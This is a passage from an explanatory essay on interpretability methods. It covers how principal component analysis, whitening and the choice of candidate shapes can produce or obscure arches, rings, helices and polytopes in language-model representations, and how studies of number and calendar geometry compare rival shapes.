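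Gupta and colleagues also filtered their inputs, keeping 12 of 32 sentence openings for the experiment on predicted hours. They excluded openings for which the model already strongly favoured one hour, because steering could hardly have changed the answer. Their result therefore covers sentences that leave the hour open. The filter makes an effect easier to find, so the failure to find one along the ring is more convincing. It may also have made the shifts of one to two hours in the other direction larger than they would be across all 32 openings.

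## How can the choice of principal components and rescaling create a shape or hide one?

After choosing a layer, a token and a set of prompts, an analyst usually chooses which principal components to plot. The components depend only on how the points' coordinates vary together, so very different clouds of points can have the same components. Dyer and Kording (2023) give an example in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, with three datasets that have exactly the same components, one of which is a line drawing of a dinosaur. Principal component analysis also tends to produce arches and circles for ordered concepts, such as years or weekdays.

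### Why an ordered sequence bends into an arch

Suppose a model represents three consecutive years as points A, B and C. The step from B to C is as long as the step from A to B but at right angles to it. The first principal component runs parallel to the line from A to C and places B halfway between them. The second component separates B from the other two. A plot of both components shows a small arch, although nothing is special about the middle year.

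The same thing happens in longer sequences. For n points in order, let G be the table of every pair's dot product, a measure of how similar the two points are. If we first subtract the mean from the points, the eigenvectors of G give their positions on the principal components. An eigenvector is a list of n numbers that changes only in size when multiplied by G.

Now suppose that the similarity of two points depends only on how far apart they are in the sequence. Multiplying a list by G then replaces each entry with a weighted sum of the entries around it, using the same weights everywhere. If the list is a wave, each pair of entries at distance s on either side of position t adds up to

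cos(k(t + s)) + cos(k(t − s)) = 2 cos(ks) cos(kt),

which is the same wave at a different size. Waves are therefore eigenvectors, apart from complications near the two ends, where some neighbours are missing. When similarity falls steadily with distance, slow waves keep the most size because neighbouring entries nearly agree, so they become the leading components.

Let t run from 0 at one end of the sequence to 1 at the other. The slowest wave that fits is half a cycle, cos(πt), which falls steadily from start to finish. The next is cos(2πt), which is high at both ends and low in the middle. Because

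cos(2πt) = 2cos²(πt) − 1,

the second component is a quadratic function of the first, and plotting one against the other gives a parabola.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that a long random walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps has exactly these cosines as its components. Component k accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first and 15% for the second. Their simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the predicted curves. A random walk is not designed to form an arch and moves into a new dimension at nearly every step, yet its first two components capture three-quarters of its variance. A high share of variance in two components is therefore weak evidence that a representation is two-dimensional.

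People have misread such plots before. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied random walks because researchers had noticed that most of the variation in a network's parameters during training lay in two components. The essay *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* describes puzzling loops in plots like these, and similar periodic effects in a 1994 book on human genetics.

Statisticians call the arch the horseshoe effect, and archaeologists, ecologists and psychologists saw it long before anyone studied language models. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) applied multidimensional scaling to the 2005 votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives and found two horseshoes, one for each party. Multidimensional scaling is a close relative of principal component analysis that starts from a table of dissimilarities. They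 then analyzed a model in which members are evenly spaced on a left-right line and similarity falls exponentially with distance.

In the solution by Diaconis and colleagues, the first two waves have frequencies of 3.67 and 6.39, compared with π (3.14) and 2π (6.28) for the exact parabola. At a frequency of 3.67, the first component turns back over roughly the last 7% of the sequence at each end, so the tips of the arch curl inwards. They point out that the second component is then not a quadratic function of the first, although this is "sometimes claimed". The arch still appears when the curve is not an exact parabola.

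An ordered sequence can also form a straight line, with all the variance in the first component, if the distance between two points is proportional to their gap in the sequence. The arch appears when distance levels off at larger gaps, so that a model's representation of 1750 is about equally far from those of 1900 and 2000.

The order along the arch can still be informative. Diaconis and colleagues compared the members' positions along the horseshoes with ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal advocacy group, and the two mostly agreed. One exception was two Republicans, Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht, who were both rated 15% but ranked 248th and 373rd in position. Each had taken the liberal side on three of the twenty votes the group chose, but never on the same one. The method was not given the members' ideology, so recovering most of the left-right order was a real finding.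 The bend reflects only that members who are far apart disagree about equally often, however far apart they are.

### Why a repeating sequence gives a circle

Months and weekdays wrap around, so every point has neighbours on both sides. A wave must complete a whole number of cycles to join up with itself. The slowest wave completes one cycle and has two versions, a cosine and a sine, shifted by a quarter of a cycle. G scales both by the same amount, so they hold equal variance and become the first two components. Plotting one against the other gives a circle, because cos²θ + sin²θ = 1.

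Both results can arise without anything resembling a calendar. Konstantin (2012), a blogger, made 1,000 copies of one random list of 250 numbers, shifted each by a random amount with the ends wrapped round, and found that the principal components were sines and cosines. In neuroscience, Shinn (2023) called such waves phantom oscillations. Dyer and Kording explain in their commentary on Shinn's paper that smoothness in time or space, or shifts between signals, is enough to produce them. They warn that plots of high-variance components will often show shapes that look interpretable.

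### Deriving the shapes from word counts

The derivation works only if similarity depends only on distance, which could easily fail for real words. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that this condition holds because of how people write. Months that are close in the year appear near each other in text more often than months that are far apart, and it hardly matters which months they are.

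They start with word embeddings, an older and simpler kind of language model that stores one fixed vector per word. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j occur close together. Earlier work had shown that a standard embedding method approximately learns the leading eigenvectors of the matrix

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ),

which is positive when two words meet more often than chance would predict. The dot product of two word vectors then roughly equals their entry in M. If the entries for months depend only on the interval between them, the argument about waves applies and the months form a circle.

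Karkada and colleagues also predict the size of each wave. They place the words at positions from −1 to 1 and let similarity fall as exp(−distance/σ), where a larger σ means a slower fall. A wave of frequency k then has an amplitude proportional to

√(2σ / (1 + σ²k²)),

so faster waves are smaller. For a sequence that wraps round, the frequencies are π, 2π, 3π and so on. For an open sequence they are not whole multiples of π and depend on σ. The lowest lies between π/2 and π and satisfies k = π − arctan(σk).

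This last formula implies that an open sequence can look like a closed ring in the first two components. If similarity falls by a factor of about 2.7 over a tenth of the sequence, the gap between the two ends of the curve is only 47% of the curve's width. If the same fall takes place over a fiftieth of the sequence, the gap shrinks to 12%, and the curve looks almost closed. The two components would hold about 34% of the variance in the first case and 8% in the second, so a low share is a warning that an apparent ring may be an open curve. The theory fits the open curve that Modell and colleagues reported for the years of the twentieth century better than the circle that Engels and colleagues saw, and it also suggests how an open curve could look like a circle.

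Karkada and colleagues tested the predictions on embeddings trained on English Wikipedia and on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. In both, the months formed a circle and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open, rippled curve. The Wikipedia curve for years had kinks at the two world wars, where the density of articles breaks the symmetry. The theory correctly predicted the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves, but usually not their absolute sizes. For the 48 contiguous US states, whose positions are two-dimensional, the leading components varied slowly across the map, as expected.

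Karkada and colleagues also set every month-to-month entry in M to zero, as if months met only by chance, and trained embeddings of 1,000 dimensions on a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order. The researchers explain this by the many other words that depend on the season. For example, "ski" occurs more with December and "beach" with August, so these words carry enough information to place the months. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to rebuild the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

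Even here, the picture depended on a choice by Karkada and colleagues, who left out "May" when computing the principal components for the Wikipedia embeddings. They disclose this and have a good reason, since "may" is also a verb, which shifts the word's vector out of place. Gemma's activations provide a check, because the prompt "The month of the year is May" removes the ambiguity, and the distortion fades in later layers.

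### A real shape can say little about computation

A word embedding is a lookup table, so it can't work out which month comes five months after November, but its vectors for the months form a ring. We would therefore expect to find the same ring in a language model that had only learned which words appear together. The ring is real, and an analyst could find it again with other data, but it doesn't show that the model uses the ring to calculate. GPT-2, for example, has a ring of weekdays but does no better than guessing at weekday arithmetic.

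Karkada and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. They write that representations matter because models exploit their geometry, and cite work on arithmetic and on deciding where to break a line of text. They treat studying a shape's origin and studying its use as closely related research programmes. Explanations of a particular shape's origin and use can both be right, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. For example, word counts explain why months lie on a circle, while experiments that alter the circle can show whether the model uses it.

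The theory also gives analysts a baseline. If word counts already predict that the months form a circle, reporting another circle adds little. A departure from the prediction, such as years that cluster in the model but not in the text, would be more informative.

### Keeping two, three or ten components

The number of components an analyst keeps determines how many waves are visible. The table shows what to expect when similarity falls smoothly with distance. The last column uses Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's formula for a random walk.

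| Components kept | Open sequence, such as years | Repeating sequence, such as months | Share of a random walk's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A line in roughly the right order | Two halves of the year folded onto each other | 61% |
| 2 | An arch | A circle | 76% |
| 3 | An arch with a twist | A saddle | 83% |
| 10 | A curve with many fine ripples | Waves of one to five cycles a year | 94% |

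An analyst might describe the months as a circle when using two principal components and as a saddle when using three. Karkada and colleagues call the saddle a "calendar Pringle", and in their theory it is the circle plus the next wave. Both shapes are views of the same arrangement, so a claim about the shape should state the number of components.

Keeping only a few components also distorts distances. Every step of a random walk has roughly the same length, but in the two-component plot the points crowd together near the ends of the arch, because both cosines flatten out there. Five percent of the way in from an end, neighbouring points are just over a quarter as far apart as they are at their widest spacing. A reader could easily mistake the crowding for two clusters.

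Extra components restore some of this detail. Karkada and colleagues trained linear probes to read the year from word embeddings, and the error on the training years fell steadily as they kept more components. The fast waves that look like ripples help to tell 1931 from 1932. But more components don't always reduce the error on new years. With 60 training years, the error on the others peaked at 60 components, where the probe could fit the training years exactly.

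For short cycles, ten components may be more than the data contain. Seven weekday centroids vary along at most six dimensions, and a smooth ring fills these with waves of one, two and three cycles a week. Keeping all six components discards nothing, so the only choice of components left is which to plot.

### Dropping the first component or choosing the clearest plane

The first principal component, the direction with the most variance, often has nothing to do with the concept being studied. In Gemma, Karkada and colleagues found that the first component for US states mainly separated names with two tokens, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest. They dropped it, and the geographical pattern appeared in the next components. Engels and colleagues skipped a first component that tracked how strongly a cluster fired. In both cases, plotting the first two components would have mixed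 the shape with unrelated variation.

Dropping the first component is risky because it may be part of the shape. In an ordinary open sequence, dropping it leaves cos(2πt) and cos(3πt). The curve they trace starts at one corner of the plot and ends at another, crossing itself at a point it reaches one-sixth and again five-sixths of the way along. For the years 1900 to 1999, that would put roughly 1916 and 1983 in the same place, and the years between them would form a closed loop even though the original sequence was open.

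An analyst can check whether a discarded component belongs in the analysis by plotting it against the concept. If it rises or falls steadily from 1900 to 1999, it is the slow wave and should stay. If it tracks the number of tokens or the length of the prompt, and is unrelated to the year, there is a case for removing it. Showing the plot with and without the component helps, because a component can track both the year and prompt length when, for example, later dates happen to come in longer prompts.

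Choosing the clearest pair of components has a similar problem. In a smooth ring of the days of the week, the third and fourth components complete two cycles a week. They also place the seven days on a perfect circle, but in the order Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday. Someone looking only for a circle would accept this plane as readily as the one with the days in calendar order. With twelve months, the same pair of components puts each month on top of the one six months away, such as January and July, so the plot shows a ring of six points.

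If an analyst picks a plane because it shows the days in order, the order is not an independent finding, since the analyst used the labels to choose the plane. The evidence is stronger if the analyst picks the plane by a rule that doesn't depend on the order, such as taking the leading pair of components with nearly equal variance.

### Distances and angles depend on the coordinates

Principal component analysis ranks directions by variance, which assumes that a unit of distance means the same in every direction. This isn't necessarily true in a neural network. In one common type of word embedding, each word has a vector w for its own meaning and a second vector w′ for its role as context, and the model uses only the dot products w·w′. Multiplying every w by an invertible matrix A, and every w′ by the inverse of A's transpose, leaves the dot products and therefore the model's predictions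 unchanged, but it can stretch a circle of months into a long ellipse. Karkada and colleagues acknowledge this freedom in an appendix and remove it by assuming a particular starting point for training.

The last step of a language model has the same structure. It multiplies the final activation by an unembedding vector for each token in the vocabulary to get the logits. Stretching the activations along one direction and shrinking the unembedding vectors along it by the same factor would change the angles between activations but not the logits.

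Any such change keeps straight lines straight, closed curves closed, and midpoints halfway between their endpoints. But it can change whether a loop is round, whether two directions are perpendicular, which day lies nearest to Monday, and how the principal components rank. It is therefore safer to claim that the months form a closed loop than that they form a circle, and a claim that two concepts are perpendicular needs a reason for choosing those coordinates.

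Rescaling to unit length, as Modell and colleagues did, goes further because it doesn't stretch all points alike. It moves each point towards or away from the origin until it sits on a sphere. Points along a straight line that misses the origin end up on an arc, so the rescaling alone can produce a curve. It can also remove unwanted variation, such as differences in activation strength. An analyst who reports a curve after this step should check that the data were curved before it.

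#### Whitening

A more drastic option is whitening, which subtracts the mean and rescales the cloud until it varies equally in every direction. Applied to the seven weekday centroids alone, it would put every pair of days equally far apart. The slow and fast waves would have equal size, so no plane would stand out and the ring would disappear. Analysts usually compute the rescaling from a much larger set of vectors, which makes the effect less complete but still tends to obscure the ring.

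Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, used whitening as an answer to the problem of coordinates. They wanted a space in which concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, are perpendicular, and they obtained it by whitening the unembedding vectors. If γ(y) is the vector for token y, its whitened version is

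g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ]),

where E[γ] is the mean over the vocabulary and Cov(γ) describes how the vectors spread around it.

In this space they estimated a vector for each of more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into categories. They reported that a concept's vector is perpendicular to the difference between a subcategory's vector and its own. For example, the vector for "animal" is at right angles to the difference between "mammal" and "animal". They also reported that categories form polytopes, which are many-dimensional versions of triangles and pyramids. One such polytope has a corner for each of mammal, bird, fish and reptile. An early version of the paper won a best paper award at a 2024 workshop on interpreting neural networks.

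In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code with the same settings on inputs that should not have produced the same geometry. They first tested emotions. Joy and sadness are opposites and should point in roughly opposite directions, but after whitening their directions were perpendicular. The researchers then made up five categories, each a list of around a hundred unrelated objects, and found the same right angles and polytopes. Finally, they replaced the model's unembedding matrix with a random, untrained one, and real animal categories still produced both patterns.

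#### Six tokens and a made-up hierarchy

Golechha and colleagues explain the result with a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, in a space of six dimensions. With as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can make all six vectors perpendicular and equally long. Now invent a hierarchy. Call a, b and c "bleggs" and the other three "rubes", and call a, on its own, a "lant". Represent each category by the average of its tokens:

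blegg = (a + b + c)/3, lant = a.

If the vectors have length 1, the dot product of blegg with lant is 1/3, and the dot product of blegg with itself is also 1/3. Therefore

blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0,

which is the relation reported for animals and mammals. It would hold for any other way of sorting the six tokens. (Golechha and colleagues add the token vectors instead of averaging them. With a plain sum this product is −2, so their example needs the average to work, though their other two relations hold either way.)

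Gemma 2B, the model in the original study, has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be perpendicular, but they can come close. The dot product of two random vectors of length 1 in n dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n. For n = 2,048, the standard deviation is 0.022, which corresponds to about 1.3 degrees from a right angle. Golechha and colleagues conclude that a measured dot product would have to be clearly smaller than 0.022 to count as evidence of special structure.

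The polytopes arise even more easily. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and four form a pyramid unless they lie in one plane. In 2,048 dimensions, a handful of category vectors will almost never meet one of these exceptions by chance, so nearly any small set of categories forms a polytope with a corner for each category.

The patterns in the pictures also appear with nonsense categories and with an untrained matrix, so they don't show that the model learned meaningful categories through training. The title of the critics' earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, sums up this complaint. Their experiments don't rule out a real hierarchy of animals in Gemma, but the right angles aren't evidence of one, because a made-up hierarchy gives the same angles after whitening.

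Park and colleagues' work also changed between versions. One abstract describes simple categories as simplices (the polytopes with the fewest possible corners) and hierarchically related concepts as orthogonal, and it reports tests only on Gemma. The conference abstract refers more generally to polytopes and to a proven relationship between hierarchy and geometry, and it adds tests on Meta's LLaMA-3. It reports no comparison with nonsense categories or untrained weights. Adding a second trained model doesn't address the objection, because the critics obtained the pattern without any trained model. A useful baseline would be to run real and made-up categories of the same size through the same procedure and report how much the results differ.

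The geometry of real hierarchies may differ from that of made-up ones. Karkada and colleagues list the geometry of hierarchies among the things their theory doesn't yet explain, and a later paper offers an explanation in its title, *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026). Words for animals appear in similar sentences, but the words in a random list don't. If co-occurrence does shape real hierarchies, made-up ones should lack that part of the structure. The difference would be hard to detect in coordinates that make almost everything perpendicular.

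## How is a shape family chosen, and can rival shapes be compared fairly?

Before fitting a shape, an analyst must choose a set of candidate shapes, called the shape family. The fitting procedure can only return a member of that family. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to number representations in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their work is a good case to study because they explain how they arrived at the helix and what they compared it with.

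### The number helix

They began with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They gave it 360 whole numbers, starting at 0, and took the activations after its first layer. For the numbers 0 to 99, the first principal component rose almost in a straight line. A Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence into waves, showed strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they modelled the activation for a number a as

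h(a) = C · B(a),

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/Tₖ), sin(2πa/Tₖ)],

where C is a matrix of fitted weights and T₁ to Tₖ are the periods. With one period, this is an ordinary helix, like a coiled spring. With several, each period has its own circle and all the circles share one straight direction.

Kantamneni and Tegmark used the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first three come from the Fourier transform. The authors say they are cautious about slow waves, but that they included 100 because its wave was large and our number system is base 10. The second reason is a belief they held before looking at the model.

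Their caution is justified because a wave with period 100 completes only one cycle between 0 and 99, so nothing in the data repeats and any smooth bend would produce a similar wave. The wave also overlaps with the line. Over this range, sin(2πa/100) has a correlation of −0.78 with a, so a regression can partly replace one with the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark found this overlap in their fitted weights too.

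The period of 2 depends on how many numbers the researchers analysed. It appears with 360 numbers but not with 361. A transform of 361 numbers has no wave that repeats exactly every two numbers, so an odd-even pattern spreads over neighbouring frequencies. They chose 360 because it has more divisors. They call this sensitivity a limitation and defend the period with later experiments in which it affected the model's answers.

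A strong wave also does not guarantee that a model separates numbers into distinct groups. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in every model they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. They then trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text. The LSTM had the stronger wave at period 10, but a linear probe could not read a number's last digit from it. On the transformer, the probe scored 85 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A wave at period 10 means that the averages for the ten last digits differ, but the numbers that share a last digit may be so scattered that the groups overlap.

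Other evidence for the short periods is stronger. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, tested six models on numbers in ordinary sentences. Probes built from waves read numbers absent from the training data better than other kinds of probe did. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, trained probes for every period from 1 to 150 on addition problems in Llama 3.1 8B, and reliably recovered periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. It is well established that numbers have repeating features, but the list of periods still varies between studies.

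### What the helix had to beat

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by activation patching, which means replacing activations while the model runs. They gave the model a problem such as a′ + b, replaced the activation at a′ with the helix's fitted value for a different number a, and measured how much the logit for a + b rose. If the fit preserves the information the model uses to add, that logit should rise.

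They compared the helix with the real activation for a, with the leading principal components, with the same circles without the line, and with a polynomial in a. The helix, the polynomial and the principal components each had nine terms. The table gives the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J, in logits for the real activation and as a percentage of that figure for each substitute.

| Task | Real activation (logits) | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial | Principal components |
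|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 86% | 82% | 37% | 74% |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 95% | 88% | 39% | 83% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 83% | 78% | 83% | 96% |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 66% | 62% | 62% | 85% |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 113% | 114% | 90% | 102% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 68% | 65% | 44% | 71% |

For addition, the helix recovers most of the effect of the real activation and more than twice as much as a polynomial with the same number of terms. This is strong evidence that the model adds with repeating features. The evidence for the straight part of the helix is weaker, because the circles alone do nearly as well and the period-100 wave can partly replace the line. On three of the six tasks the helix does worse than the principal components, and for division by 5 it only matches the polynomial. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model uses the helix for addition and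 may use additional structure for other tasks.

### Why a flexible shape nearly always fits better

A helix includes a straight line as a special case, because its wave terms can have zero weight. It therefore never fits worse than a line on the data used for fitting, and it fits better whenever the activations depart from a line in almost any way.

Suppose a model places the numbers 0 to 99 on an arch. One coordinate rises steadily with the number, and the other is the squared distance from the middle of the range. A straight line explains none of the second coordinate's variance, but a wave with period 100 explains about 92% of it. An analyst who compared only these two shapes would report a helix, although nothing in the arch repeats. A quadratic curve would fit perfectly, so the polynomial that Kantamneni and Tegmark compared with the helix was a more informative rival than a line would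 have been. They also fitted the helix to the numbers in a random order, and that version had no meaningful effect on the model's answers, so the formula isn't flexible enough to succeed with any arrangement.

Papers can also describe the same waves as different shapes. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) describes the ten digits in a model trained to multiply as the corners of a pentagonal prism. A wave with period 5 puts the digits on a pentagon, and a wave with period 2 lifts the odd digits above the even ones. The number helix contains both waves, so the two shapes are more similar than their names suggest.

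Analysts sometimes extend the shape family after seeing the data. *Do Music Foundation Models Embed Pitch in Helical Structure?* (2026) starts from a standard helix for musical pitch, then lets the radius change with pitch to capture cone-like shapes that appeared in the experiments. This is sensible exploration, but because the data suggested the changing radius, a good fit to the same data is not independent evidence for it.

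A family can also be too narrow. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) fitted a line, a logarithm and a power law to the distances between numbers in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The logarithm fit better than the line at all 16 layers of the main analysis in both models. At the best layers for numbers in Llama, the logarithm explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, and the line explained 14% to 32%. Cacioli planned to look for repeating patterns only if the three shapes explained less than 20% at most layers. The lowest figure was 68%, so Cacioli did not run that analysis.

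Cacioli's inputs would have hidden most repeating patterns anyway. Of the 17 test numbers from 10 upwards, 16 are multiples of 10, and a wave with period 2, 5 or 10 has the same value at every multiple of 10. The study is good evidence that models squeeze large numbers together, but it isn't evidence against a helix.

### Four claims about one shape

In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) built a more formal comparison for the three models in which Kantamneni and Tegmark had found the helix. They separated four claims: that a concept can be decoded from the activations, that the activations form a particular shape, that the shape belongs to this concept rather than a related one, and that the model's output depends on it.

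They used two-digit addition and multiplication, kept only problems that the model answered correctly, and always read the activation at the equals sign that ends the prompt. They defined 108 concepts, such as the two numbers, their digits, the carries and the digits of the answer. Before the analysis, they either left the activations unchanged, removed the direction of the answer token, or rescaled them to unit length. Three models, five layers, 108 concepts and these three preprocessing options give 4,860 combinations.

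The running example is 23 × 17 = 391. The product of the units digits, 3 × 7 = 21, determines the answer's last digit, 1. A probe for the last digit could therefore succeed by reading the units product, even if the model had no separate representation of the last digit.

The first stage tests decodability. For the last digit, the researchers sort the problems into ten groups (23 × 17 = 391 goes in the group for 1) and compute each group's centroid. They keep the directions along which the centroids vary more than in 99% of 1,000 random shuffles of the labels. Without preprocessing, 89% of the 1,620 combinations had at least one such direction. But for about 80% of concept pairs in addition and 90% in multiplication, the directions overlapped more than expected by chance. Finding a concept this way is therefore weak evidence that it has its own representation.

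#### Scoring the shapes

The second stage fits seven shapes within the directions the first stage kept. In the table, v is the concept's value, s is v rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and ω is 2π divided by the period. The last column shows how often each shape scored best among the 1,457 combinations with a fit.

| Shape | Adjustable features | Times best |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic baseline | s, s², s³ | 13 |
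| Line | s | 0 |
| Circle | cos ωv, sin ωv | 4 |
| Open helix | cos ωv, sin ωv, s | 2 |
| Concentric | A circle with a small fixed drift in its radius | 0 |
| Torus | Two circles with different periods | 230 |
| Ribbon | cos ωv, sin ωv, s, s·cos ωv, s·sin ωv | 1,208 |

The score is the marginal likelihood, also called the evidence. Let W be the weights that stretch and rotate a shape into position. The evidence for the shape is

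Z = ∫ p(data | W, shape) p(W) dW,

where p(W) is the prior, which describes how plausible each set of weights is before seeing the data. An ordinary fit takes the best weights, but the evidence averages over all of them. A flexible shape can produce many different arrangements, most of them unlike the data, and these lower its average. It wins only if the data need the flexibility.

Kumar and colleagues select the best named shape if its log evidence exceeds that of the cubic baseline by at least 5 nats, which means the data are e⁵, or about 150, times as probable under the shape as under the baseline. They require 10 nats if the concept has six or fewer values. For their strictest grade, the shape must also lead the runner-up by the same margin, stay ahead under nine combinations of settings, and predict held-out problems about as well as any rival. A ribbon or a torus won all 338 comparisons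 that met this grade. For the last digit of a product, the ribbon scored best in GPT-J and Llama and the torus in Pythia.

How hard the cubic baseline is to beat depends on the concept. A cubic changes direction at most twice, so it can't follow a last digit that goes through ten cycles between 0 and 99, and almost any repeating shape will beat it there. It is much harder to beat for a concept with only one smooth cycle, where it explains about 92% of the variance in a cosine and 99% in a sine.

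#### Owned or inherited

The third stage asks whose shape it is. For 46 of the 108 concepts, Kumar and colleagues listed related concepts before running any experiment. They delete the directions of these related concepts from the activations and fit the shapes again. If g is the selected shape's lead over the baseline before the removal and g⊥ its lead afterwards, they compute

Δ = g − g⊥.

They call the shape owned if Δ is negative, meaning its lead grew, and inherited otherwise. Of 1,330 verdicts, 253 (19%) were owned and 1,077 (81%) were inherited.

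All 30 verdicts for the last digit of a product were inherited, but the arithmetic made this almost certain. The units products that end in 1 are 1, 21 and 81, so the centroid for the digit 1 is a weighted average of their centroids. Deleting the directions of the units product therefore leaves almost nothing of the last digit.

The sum of the two tens digits in an addition problem gave the opposite result. At layer 20 of GPT-J, deleting the directions of the two digits removed 70% of the variance, yet the ribbon's lead grew from 29,580 to 55,758 nats. The model seems to represent this sum in a way that the separate digits don't account for.

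Feucht and colleagues reached a similar question in a different way. Llama 3.1 8B has a ring of months, but it uses shapes that represent numbers to work out which month comes six months after August. It adds 6 and 8 with the same base-10 features it uses for ordinary numbers, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February.

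#### Whether the output depends on it

In the fourth stage, Kumar and colleagues remove directions from the activation at the equals sign by replacing its component along those directions with the average. Removing everything the probe found lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on average. Removing only the directions that the shape occupies (at most five, compared with a median of nine for the probe) lowered it by 7.7 points, or 61% as much. This share ranged from 32% for addition in Llama to 70% for addition in GPT-J.

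They also compared each removal with removing random directions. For the last digit of a product, removing the shape's directions lowered the correct answer's logit by 0.78 more than random removal did in GPT-J, 0.40 more in Llama and 0.82 more in Pythia. They counted an effect of at least 0.5 logits as causal use. By that standard, the models used 41% of owned shapes and 42% of inherited ones, so ownership didn't predict use. Only 46 of the 1,330 combinations passed all four tests.

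This stage tests whether the five dimensions matter, but not whether the last digits form a curve within them. Removing those dimensions would do the same damage if the ten digits formed ten separate clusters there, with no ribbon connecting them.

A model can also represent a curve but use only a straight part of it. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5 7B for the larger of two numbers. The activations for the numbers formed a curve, but the researchers could often change the model's answer by changing its activation along a single direction. The shape that best fits a set of activations may therefore not describe what the model uses in a particular task.

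### How much depends on the method's own choices

The pipeline replaces judgement by eye with fixed rules, but Kumar and colleagues had to choose those rules, and the list of shapes matters most. The ribbon and the torus have more adjustable features than any other candidate, and one or the other scored best in 1,438 of 1,457 fits. The evidence does penalise flexibility, but the penalty is small when there are thousands of problems. Each extra weight lowers the log evidence by roughly ½ ln N nats for N data points, which is 4.5 nats for the 8,415 addition problems that GPT-J solved. An extra feature that explains 1% of the leftover variance in one direction gains about 42 nats, so explaining roughly a tenth of a percent can be enough to offset the penalty.

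The median lead among strongly supported comparisons for the main concepts was 10,866 nats. A lead that large means the data clearly distinguish the winner from the baseline, but the winner may still be a poor description. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) notes that when every candidate is wrong, the probability eventually concentrates on the one closest to the truth. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018), a study of evolutionary trees, adds that when the candidates are almost equally wrong, the method can support one with high confidence and reject the others. The label "ribbon" therefore means that ribbon was the best of the seven shapes compared. Reporting the share of variation between centroids that each shape explains would also help, because that share doesn't grow with the number of problems.

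The priors matter less. Kumar and colleagues chose the prior variance that maximised the evidence of the best shape, but their strictest grade requires the same shape to win at three other values. They did not vary a factor of 0.1 that shrinks the prior variance of the ribbon's two extra features. Removing it would change the score by about ½ ln 10, or 1.2 nats, per weight. The total over nine directions is about 21 nats, which is small compared with a lead of thousands. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) notes that, in general, the prior loses influence as the sample grows, but a wrong model remains a problem.

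The lists of related concepts affect the ownership results more directly. Most lists contain the quantities used to compute the concept in written arithmetic. For example, the carry in a product is tested against the units product, but not the reverse. Kumar and colleagues report that the digits of the answer and the carries own none of their 217 shapes, while quantities from earlier in the calculation own some of theirs. This one-way testing could account for much of the pattern. Leaving a related concept off a list can also make a shape look owned. Of the 253 owned shapes, 108 belong to the larger number, the smaller number and the differences between them, and the lists for these concepts contain only the two numbers.

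The rule for ownership is also stricter than the word "inherited" suggests, because a shape counts as inherited unless its lead over the baseline grows after the removal. A shape whose lead fell from 3,000 to 2,900 nats would count as inherited, even though it still beat the baseline by far more than the required 5 nats. So would a shape that the removal left unchanged, although that is what one would expect from a concept with directions of its own. Only four verdicts lay within 5 nats of zero, so borderline cases are not the issue. The 81% is the share of shapes whose lead failed to grow, and the share that related concepts fully explain could be much smaller. Counting the shapes that still beat the baseline by the required 5 nats after the removal would separate the two.

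Kumar and colleagues applied the same thresholds to every combination, which kept them from tuning the rules to individual results. But they tried other values for only four: the minimum number of problems per concept value, the prior variance, the cut-off for causal use, and the error rate of one permutation test. They checked the minimum number of problems only for its effect on decodability. Among the main concepts, raising the cut-off for causal use from 0.5 logits to 1 logit reduces the number of combinations that pass from 154 to 66 of 337, so the total of 46 would probably shrink too. That total also counts some results more than once, since the 46 come from 26 distinct combinations of model, task, layer and concept. Five of these passed under all three kinds of preprocessing.

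### Why the ribbon doesn't refute the helix

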